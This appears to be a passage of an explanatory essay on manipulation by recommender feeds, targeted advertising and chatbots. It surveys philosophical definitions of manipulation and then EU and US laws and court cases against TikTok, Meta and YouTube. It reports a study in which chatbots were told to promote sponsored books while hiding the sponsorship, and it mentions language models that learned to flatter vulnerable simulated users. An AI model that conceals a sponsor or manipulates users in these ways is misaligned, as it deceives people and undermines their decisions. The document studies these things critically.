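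The researchers then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine interest. But when people learned which books were sponsored and could decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share barely changed among people who had used the search page, so those who had talked to a chatbot seem to have objected mainly to how it had influenced them.

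## When influence counts as manipulation

The e-book readers who changed their minds after learning which books were sponsored seem to have objected to how the chatbot influenced them. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence objectionable in this way, and their definitions of manipulation lead to different verdicts on feeds, advertisements and assistants.

The working definition given earlier was influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains why this is hard to make exact. If "bypassing" is taken literally, it covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but not guilt trips, because guilt works through a person's thinking. If it means any influence other than rational argument, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

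### Hidden, faulty and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on a person's decision that exploits a weakness in how she decides. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by examining her decision. They argue that people are under many influences without feeling manipulated because they can usually notice an influence, allow for it and still make up their own minds. People can't allow for a hidden influence, so they may pursue a goal they didn't choose, or act for reasons they wouldn't accept as their own. Persuasion and coercion, such as a robber's threat, are not manipulation under this definition because both are open.

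But some manipulation seems open too. Susser and colleagues reply that people who use guilt or temptation usually try to hide it, and that an attempt the target sees through has failed as manipulation. Their reply doesn't fit a teenager who openly nags his parents for a phone and often gets it.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to move someone further from an ideal for her beliefs, attention, desires or emotions. Ideally, her beliefs are true, she attends to the ones that matter for the decision at hand, her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the situation. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job. The reminder is true but irrelevant to the decision, and Jack hopes it will make her too anxious to stand up to him.

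This definition covers temptation and sulking as well as lies. It fits peer pressure less well, because peer pressure can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader version in which manipulation works by causing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's own better judgement. His 1996 definition also relies on the influencer's own standards, so an activist who sincerely thinks a situation calls for anger isn't manipulating people by making them angry. Software has no opinions about what a situation calls for, so the definition is awkward to apply to a feed.

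In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when someone wants another person to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but Klenk (2024), *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames it indifference because manipulators often plan very carefully. He cites an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. On Klenk's view, she is still manipulating the voters.

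Klenk's view suits software because it depends on an influence's function, not on what anyone intended. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, and nothing in it checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer a reason to watch. But the definition is very broad. It would cover a music app that plays whatever keeps people listening, and Klenk accepts that it often covers parents of small children. He avoids condemning the parents by treating "manipulation" as a neutral word, so calling a feed manipulative doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

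Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, focuses more on technique. She uses the term hypernudge for guidance that is personal and constantly updated. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route to a driver, tracks whether she follows it and changes its suggestion if she doesn't, whereas a speed hump nudges every driver in the same way, including the driver of an ambulance. Yeung points out that a single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people at once. She also sets out two criticisms of nudging. The nudger may have an illegitimate purpose, and exploiting people's mental shortcuts may be disrespectful even when the purpose is good.

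*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines a hypernudge more exactly, as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. Personalisation alone isn't enough, since a simple script can text students once a week about whichever part of a financial aid form they haven't finished. Google Maps fits the definition, but few drivers would say that it manipulates them, since they chose the destination. The concept therefore helps explain how an influence can be strong and hard to notice, but one of the other definitions is needed to decide whether the influence is manipulative.

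### Whether an optimiser can intend anything

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use, but doesn't settle on a single definition.

| Feature | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training | The system may never learn to act on it |
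| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves its objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Asking people about an influence may prompt them to report it |
| Harm | The person would have been better off if the system hadn't acted | People disagree about which changes are bad |

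Incentives are the easiest to study, because researchers can trace them in a diagram of causes and effects. If a feed is rewarded for replies, and a post that angers users makes them reply more, the diagram has a path from the feed's choice of post, through the user's anger, to the reward. Designers can sometimes keep a system from responding to such an incentive by training it on the false assumption that its posts don't affect the user's state. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, and it isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained model could, very rarely, do something manipulative by chance.

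One reason to include intent in the definition of manipulation is that otherwise a feed would count as manipulating a user if it showed them a harmful post once at random, even if it had no tendency to do so again. But testing for intent usually requires knowing what outcomes a system predicts, and many systems have no explicit model of the world that an investigator could inspect.

A definition that the computer scientist Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law shows the difficulty of using intent to identify manipulation. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. Suppose an advertising model has learned to show beauty products just after a girl deletes a selfie. The model arguably intends her click, because it could have shown something else, records clicks, predicts this one and benefits from it.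 It doesn't intend to exploit her insecurity, because it can't observe insecurity. If an advertiser had asked for that timing because insecure girls buy more, the advertiser would have intended to exploit her insecurity, even though she would have seen the same advertisement at the same time.

Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, and others that software can manipulate only in a loose sense. It is more practical to ask how much care the designers took. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator needs only to want a result and be reckless about how he gets it. By that standard, the case for calling Facebook manipulative grew stronger when its own researchers warned that the 2018 weights were rewarding outrage. Carroll and colleagues also stress that attributing intent to a system doesn't excuse the people who built it.

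### Three cases

The table gives the likely result of applying each definition to three cases: a feed that promotes hostile posts because they get replies, an advertisement timed to a user's low mood, and an assistant with a hidden sponsor.

| Definition | Hostile posts | Low mood | Concealed sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if the company means to exploit users | Yes, if someone chose the timing for that purpose | Yes |
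| Falling short of ideals (Noggle) | Only if someone is trying to cause unwarranted anger | Depends on the product | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a label might not change this |

The definitions disagree most about the feed. A user can't easily find out why a particular insult reached the top of her screen, so the influence is largely hidden. But the engineer who raised the weight on replies may have wanted livelier conversations, in which case nobody was trying to exploit her temper or make her angrier than she should be. Klenk's definition can still apply, whatever the engineer intended, because the formula adds the same amount for an angry reply as for a friendly one and ignores whether a post gives her any reason to respond.

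Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist who advertises to people with suspected depression at the times of day when they feel worst. They consider this manipulative because they object to what hidden influence does to a person's decision-making, even when the resulting decision is a good one. On Noggle's definition, whether such an advertisement is manipulative can depend on the product. The psychiatrist's advertisement might not be, because a depressed person has good reason to think about treatment and the advertisement may direct her attention to something relevant. An advertisement for a face cream at the same moment would exploit a feeling of worthlessness that gives her no good reason to buy the cream.

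Concealing the sponsor is the clearest case because it counts as manipulation under all three definitions. Even the e-book chatbots' flat descriptions of unsponsored books qualify, because Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation. Intent is also clear, because the operator told the model to promote certain books and hide that it was doing so.

The definitions also disagree about whether text labelled "Sponsored" is manipulative. If readers understand the label and allow for it, the influence is no longer hidden, so it isn't manipulation under a definition that requires hidden influence. But if the model still picks whichever words sell the book, regardless of the reader's reasons, it is still manipulation under a definition based on indifference to those reasons.

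### Objections to the charge

Some influence is unavoidable, but a particular deliberate influence may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man still isn't entitled to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. This is a good answer to defenders of feeds who say that selecting for attention is unavoidable because every medium has to select something. They can also say that it's normal, since editors chose alarming front pages long before recommender systems existed, but the example doesn't address that.

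A feed adapts to each reader more than a newspaper does, and critics have less to examine because nobody else sees quite the same selection. These are differences of degree, so anyone who calls a feed manipulative because it is indifferent to readers' reasons should probably say the same about a tabloid that chooses its headlines only to sell copies.

Platforms can also point out that people choose to use them and often like what they see, though the Twitter audit found mixed evidence on whether they like it. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms even someone who is entirely happy with her feed, because the harm is to how she decides, not to the outcome. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better.

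Critics think this claims too much. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people able to make their own choices, and that some forms of it, such as those common in courtship, are harmless or even valuable. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. This seems right. A satisfied user may have been manipulated, but her satisfaction is a reason to ask what she has lost.

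None of the definitions sets a minimum effect, so a feed that shifts opinions by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation could still count as manipulative. Yeung used Facebook's emotion experiment, which had tiny effects, to illustrate the worry about illegitimate purposes. The average effect can also be small when a few people are affected a lot. If a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is one point.

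The size of an effect matters in judging how serious the wrong is. It may also matter under the hidden-influence definition, by which an attempt that changes nobody's decision has failed. Klenk's definition concerns the manipulator's action, so a company could act manipulatively towards millions of people while influencing hardly any of them. Michael Phillips, who reviewed a large body of evidence on advertising in 1997, concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power. Much of the evidence on microtargeting suggests the same is true there.

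### Whether awareness removes the wrong

Even if manipulation has to be hidden, Susser and colleagues don't think a notice is enough to prevent it. They accept that people can take an influence into account once they know about it, but think a person would also need to know who is trying to influence her, how and why. Yeung likewise argues that notice and consent don't resolve the concerns about hypernudges.

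Klenk goes further and argues that people can be manipulated even when they are aware of the influence. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still feels more resentment towards the left after reading her feed. In another example, Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

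He also objects to what the hidden-influence definition implies about responsibility. Under that definition, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice, which suggests that victims are partly to blame. The definition also gives governments an excuse to educate the public instead of restricting companies, since educating the public is usually easier.

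Carroll and colleagues take the opposite view. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. Marianne's case fits neither description. She doesn't want the resentment, but nobody has forced it on her or taken away her other options. Her case suggests that knowing about an influence removes the wrong only if the person can use that knowledge to resist the influence or agree to it. Warnings about personality-matched political advertisements failed, which suggests that people often can't use such knowledge.

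### By whose standard is a change bad?

Manipulation is harder to identify when a system changes what a person wants. Suppose a woman joins a video app to learn carpentry, and a year later she spends an hour a day watching celebrity gossip and enjoys it. The app has wasted her time by her old standards but served her well by her new ones.

Neither standard works by itself. Judging by her earlier tastes would count against welcome new interests, as in the jazz example. Judging by her later tastes would justify almost any change, as long as it was thorough enough. The penalty described earlier compares her with how she would have changed under random recommendations. But a change isn't good just because it would have happened anyway, and Carroll and colleagues ask what follows if people would have become more polarised even without the system.

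They suggest asking people twice. A platform could ask a user how much time she wants to spend on it next month, and ask her afterwards whether she approves of how she has changed. If she objects both times, the change is bad by either standard. If she objected at first but approves afterwards, she may have discovered something she enjoys, or the platform may have weakened her judgement. Her answers alone can't show which. An investigator would also need to know how the platform changed her, and a definition of manipulation to judge it by.

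Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose relying on meta-preferences, or what people want to want. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes she didn't, while one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and usually welcome changes they set out to make. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item might change a user and ask her permission before recommending it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

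Some behavioural evidence supports this idea. Most participants in the phone experiment set limits on their own use when researchers offered them the tool, so they had wishes about their habits that their ordinary use didn't reveal. Ashton and Franklin also argue that such wishes are more stable than everyday preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) makes the related argument that recommender systems can affect who people are as well as what they do.

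But a system might learn to change meta-preferences too, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, and then get permission for everything else. Asking permission also requires accurate predictions of how a video will change someone, which nobody can yet make. A platform that earns money from attention has little reason to act on a user's wish to spend less time there. And some wishes may not deserve to be granted, such as a user's wish for a feed that helps him hate his political opponents more.

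In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question whether recommender systems have a sound basis even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. The usual justification is that a recommender benefits people by estimating and satisfying their preferences. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later research has contradicted.

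Self-fulfilling predictions make this gap more serious. In the earlier ten-round example, an owner who wanted people to like topic S could promote it until they did. The system could then accurately predict that a person would click on S, but only because the promotion had made her like it. The prediction's accuracy would not be evidence that S was good for her, or that she would have chosen it if the app had given both topics the same chance.

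*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) tries to measure welfare more directly for suggestions about where to go. Past choices are an imperfect guide to people's welfare, and feedback loops can amplify the errors. The paper therefore proposes that a system check a suggestion's expected net benefit before making it, since a user sent to a disappointing restaurant has still made the journey. This is a clear improvement where the main downsides are easy to measure, as with travel time. It helps less with the carpentry student, because the value of an hour of gossip depends on her tastes, which the app has changed.

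## Laws and court cases on manipulative design

In legal cases about feeds, regulators and plaintiffs usually have to prove something narrower than manipulation, such as that a button was misleading, a risk assessment was careless or one young person was injured. The European Union has relied mainly on regulation, while the United States has relied more on lawsuits, though California also has a law on children's feeds.

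### The AI Act's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation as such. It has applied since February 2025, and two of its bans matter here. To establish a breach of the first, a regulator has to show that:

- an AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or the effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
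- someone therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The regulator again has to show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, but doesn't need to identify a manipulative technique. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

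Both bans can apply because of a system's effect alone, and the Act's preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" in the first ban seems to require intention. The European Commission, the EU's executive, resolved this in its February 2025 guidelines by focusing on what the technique does. Under the guidelines, a system can break the ban if it learned manipulative tactics in training, for example because those tactics earned good ratings. The language models that learned to flatter vulnerable simulated users would be an example. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

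Under the guidelines, most recommenders and advertisements are not prohibited. Personalised recommendations count as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and follows preferences that users can control, and personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. Examples of exploitation in the guidelines include a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively, and a system that finds people in poor postcodes who are short of money and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products.

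If a 14-year-old girl sees the beauty advertisement described earlier just after deleting a selfie, a regulator could use the second ban because of her age. If a 30-year-old woman sees it, the regulator would have to prove a manipulative technique, because a passing low mood isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. In both cases the harm must be significant. Buying one jar of face cream probably wouldn't qualify, although the preamble counts harms that build up over time.

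Article 5 would be even harder to apply to a feed that promotes hostile posts. The experiments found small average shifts in feeling, and a regulator would have to link these shifts to decisions people would not otherwise have made and to significant harm.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator doesn't have to prove harm. But *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

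Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (analysing personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). Platforms can keep the personalised version as the default, so the rule helps only people who look for the alternative. That alternative could show everyone the posts with the most replies instead of the newest ones, which would involve no profiling but might promote just as much outrage.

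The rules on advertising are stricter. Platforms may not use profiling to choose advertisements for a user they are reasonably certain is a minor. They also may not target advertisements at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. It is less clear how the second rule applies when a model has learned such a trait without labelling it, as in the earlier example of people with a gambling problem.

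Negreiro and Anaç point out that the DSA never mentions addictive design. The Commission has instead relied on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. A platform can break these rules by doing the assessment badly, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the app injured a particular person. Article 28 also requires any platform that minors can use to keep those minors safe. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that article suggest switching off by default the features that can lead to excessive use.

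### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company's risk assessment ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night.

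The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because users could easily dismiss its time-management tools and parents needed time and skill to set up parental controls. TikTok's own test supports the first criticism, since its 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender.

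Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. The company can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so it depends on whether the turnover counted is TikTok's or that of its parent company, ByteDance. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's turnover at more than €30 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about €1.8 billion. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion.

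The Commission has since looked more closely at the ranking itself. After preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July, it issued another set on 6 November about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the concern is repetition. The recommender uses a person's past reactions to choose similar videos, and a series of videos about sadness, isolation or body image may harm them even if no single video would.

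TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user marks one "Not interested", according to Loupia (2026) in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. On the TikTok test accounts described earlier, topics also often came back once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest.

Facebook and Instagram received similar preliminary findings on addictive design in July 2026. Preliminary findings don't settle whether a company broke the law, so Engadget's headline, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (Moon, 2026), goes too far. Tech Policy Press' *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children* reports that, days later, an expert panel advised the Commission to make platforms prove their services safe before offering them to children. Under such a rule, regulators wouldn't have to build each case from a company's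 own documents.

In mid-November, when that month's findings against TikTok were still preliminary, Dittmer (2026) argued in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that lasting reform would need binding design rules. The Commission has now proposed such rules.

### Two proposed EU laws

Galissaire explains that the proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to promote compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and benefits that users lose if they don't return regularly. It would also regulate AI companions and general chatbots, which mostly fall outside the DSA.

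The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would protect adults too. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every business that deals with consumers online. A blacklist would ban ten deceptive practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

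According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. Consumer law developed around purchases, but people don't buy anything when they watch another video. This clarification would make it easier for a regulator to argue that an app unfairly distorted a user's decision to keep scrolling.

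For addictive features, however, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the settings to be confusing and people to come to resent them, as happened with cookie banners. The phone experiment supports some of this worry, since its participants had help setting their limits.

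The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category, arguing that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The first point is a good reason to avoid the word "addictive" but a weaker reason to avoid regulation, because people can lose control of their time without having a recognised disorder. The second point is harder to answer, since the law would need to distinguish features that defeat people's intentions from ones they simply enjoy.

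The proposal has a gap in advertising too. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a ban on personalised advertisements that exploit any kind of consumer vulnerability, but the article on advertising covers only profiling of minors and the use of sensitive data. Someone who objected to an advertisement timed to an adult's low mood would have to rely on the proposal's broader rules. Those rules recognise personal circumstances as a source of vulnerability only if the circumstances are serious enough to impair a person's judgement.

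The European Parliament and the member states must approve both proposals before they become law, and the Digital Fairness Act would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### American juries and a settlement

American plaintiffs have mostly argued that social media apps are badly designed products. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing addictive services that harmed a young woman, and awarded $6 million in damages. TikTok had settled before the trial. Negreiro and Anaç describe the verdict as the first in which a US jury held major social media companies liable on this ground.

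In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this was a substantial cause of her injury. The experiments on social media use measure average effects, so they can't show what caused one person's injury, and the jury had to decide from the evidence about her. The verdict is therefore more useful as a warning to companies about what other juries may decide than as evidence about users in general.

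On 9 June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). AP (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation on its platforms. That was more than 60 times the Los Angeles award, but the case is less informative about feeds because it mainly concerned the danger from other users.

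A larger trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. A group of 29 states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the risks from the public and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Some projections put the possible damages above $1 trillion, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

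Meta settled before the jury decided the case. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that on 26 August the states announced Meta would pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gave the amount in court records as up to $16.8 billion. Either amount is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

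Under the proposed settlement, Meta would:

- put a "hard cap" on children's daily time and add pauses;
- stop push notifications to them during weekday school hours;
- limit "like" counts and other features that encourage comparison;
- strengthen age checks, parental controls and filters for harmful material.

The hard cap could matter most. In the phone experiment, limits that people couldn't easily override cut use by 16%. But those people had chosen their own limits, and a teenager may just open another app. The filters would remove some posts before ranking. None of these measures changes how the ranking score is calculated, so Meta could still order the remaining posts by predicted engagement during the permitted time.

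### Whether a feed is speech

California's law SB 976 takes a more direct approach by prohibiting platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent has verifiably consented. It also limits a minor's feed to an hour a day by default. By 2027 companies must assess whether each user is a minor.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation of content as protected expression. The majority had expressly left open whether feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave are also protected.

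On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accepted that moderation can express a company's values, as when it bans posts that encourage self-harm. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts she will watch them, whether or not anyone at the company likes cats. The ruling means the companies are unlikely to win, but it doesn't finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

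The predicted probabilities in a ranking score reflect users' behaviour more closely than the weights do. Facebook's 2018 decision to favour comments over likes, for example, looks more like a judgement about what people should see. Companies could argue that such weights make a feed expressive. But if a company chooses its weights only to keep people watching, it is hard to identify any message the feed expresses.

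The feed doesn't reflect users' interests very accurately either. Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that users wanted to see less than the newest ones, and a feed can also help create the interests it later detects. This doesn't help the companies much, because a feed can reflect users' interests inaccurately without expressing a message.

### Whether ranking can be a product defect

Platforms also defend themselves with Section 230, the US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have avoided this defence by suing over an app's design instead of its content. The Los Angeles judge accepted that the claims concerned product design, and the New Mexico court reached a similar conclusion.

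Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that this distinction between design and content does not hold. He imagines an Instagram that shows only videos of drying paint, with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. He says nobody would become addicted to it, so any harm must come from the content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory", because what social media services offer is other people's content. Both worry that small sites could be sued over the order of their posts, since every forum sorts posts somehow.

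The thought experiment shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design may still contribute to it. Similarly, a car needs fuel to be driven into a crash, but defective brakes can still contribute to the crash. Use fell in both the Netflix autoplay experiment and the Indian experiment with random posts, which changed the design without changing the available content.

Masnick's argument is stronger against claims about ranking than against claims about other features. A court can decide whether an app should send children notifications at 2 a.m. without looking at any posts. But if a plaintiff complains that a feed showed her too many videos about self-harm, the court has to consider what the videos contained, and choosing which items to show is what publishers do.

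Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), another court held that arranging users' posts by algorithm is part of publishing, so Section 230 protects it.

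The companies' two defences also conflict. The more a company insists that its feed expresses its own views, the harder it is to describe the feed as other people's content. If it calls the feed an automatic response to users' behaviour, it strengthens its Section 230 defence but weakens its free speech defence, as Davila's ruling illustrates.

### What each law can change

None of the legal routes in the table strictly requires proof that a company intended to manipulate people. They differ more in whether someone has to prove harm and in how much a remedy can change the ranking.

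| Route | What someone has to prove | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique or exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Any AI system, including one that ranks posts |
| DSA, Article 25 | An interface that deceives, manipulates or distorts decisions | Mainly buttons, menus and prompts |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | A poor risk assessment or weak safeguards | The whole service, including the recommender |
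| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | An addictive feature without a proper off switch | Features that users choose to switch off |
| US negligence claim | Carelessness that substantially caused one person's injury | Damages, which may lead a company to change its design |
| California's SB 976 | A personalised feed shown to a minor without a parent's consent | Personalisation for minors |

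Article 5 could apply to the ranking objective, but it requires the most proof. SB 976 requires much less proof and removes personal predictions from a minor's feed, though a platform could still rank posts by their popularity among all users. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* calls for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors. This ban would prohibit the objective itself, but the Parliament's call is not legally binding.

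The DSA's risk rules are the most promising existing way to change a feed for adults as well. The Commission can require a platform to reduce a risk without specifying a ranking formula, which is sensible because the same weights can produce very different feeds when the predictions change. The Commission would then have to check whether the new feed was better, because a platform could appear to comply by lowering the weight on replies while its model still ranked the same angry posts highly using other signals. The Commission has already obtained internal data from TikTok, so it could ask for a randomised comparison of the old and new rankers that measures outcomes such as repetition of harmful topics, late-night use and users' own ratings.
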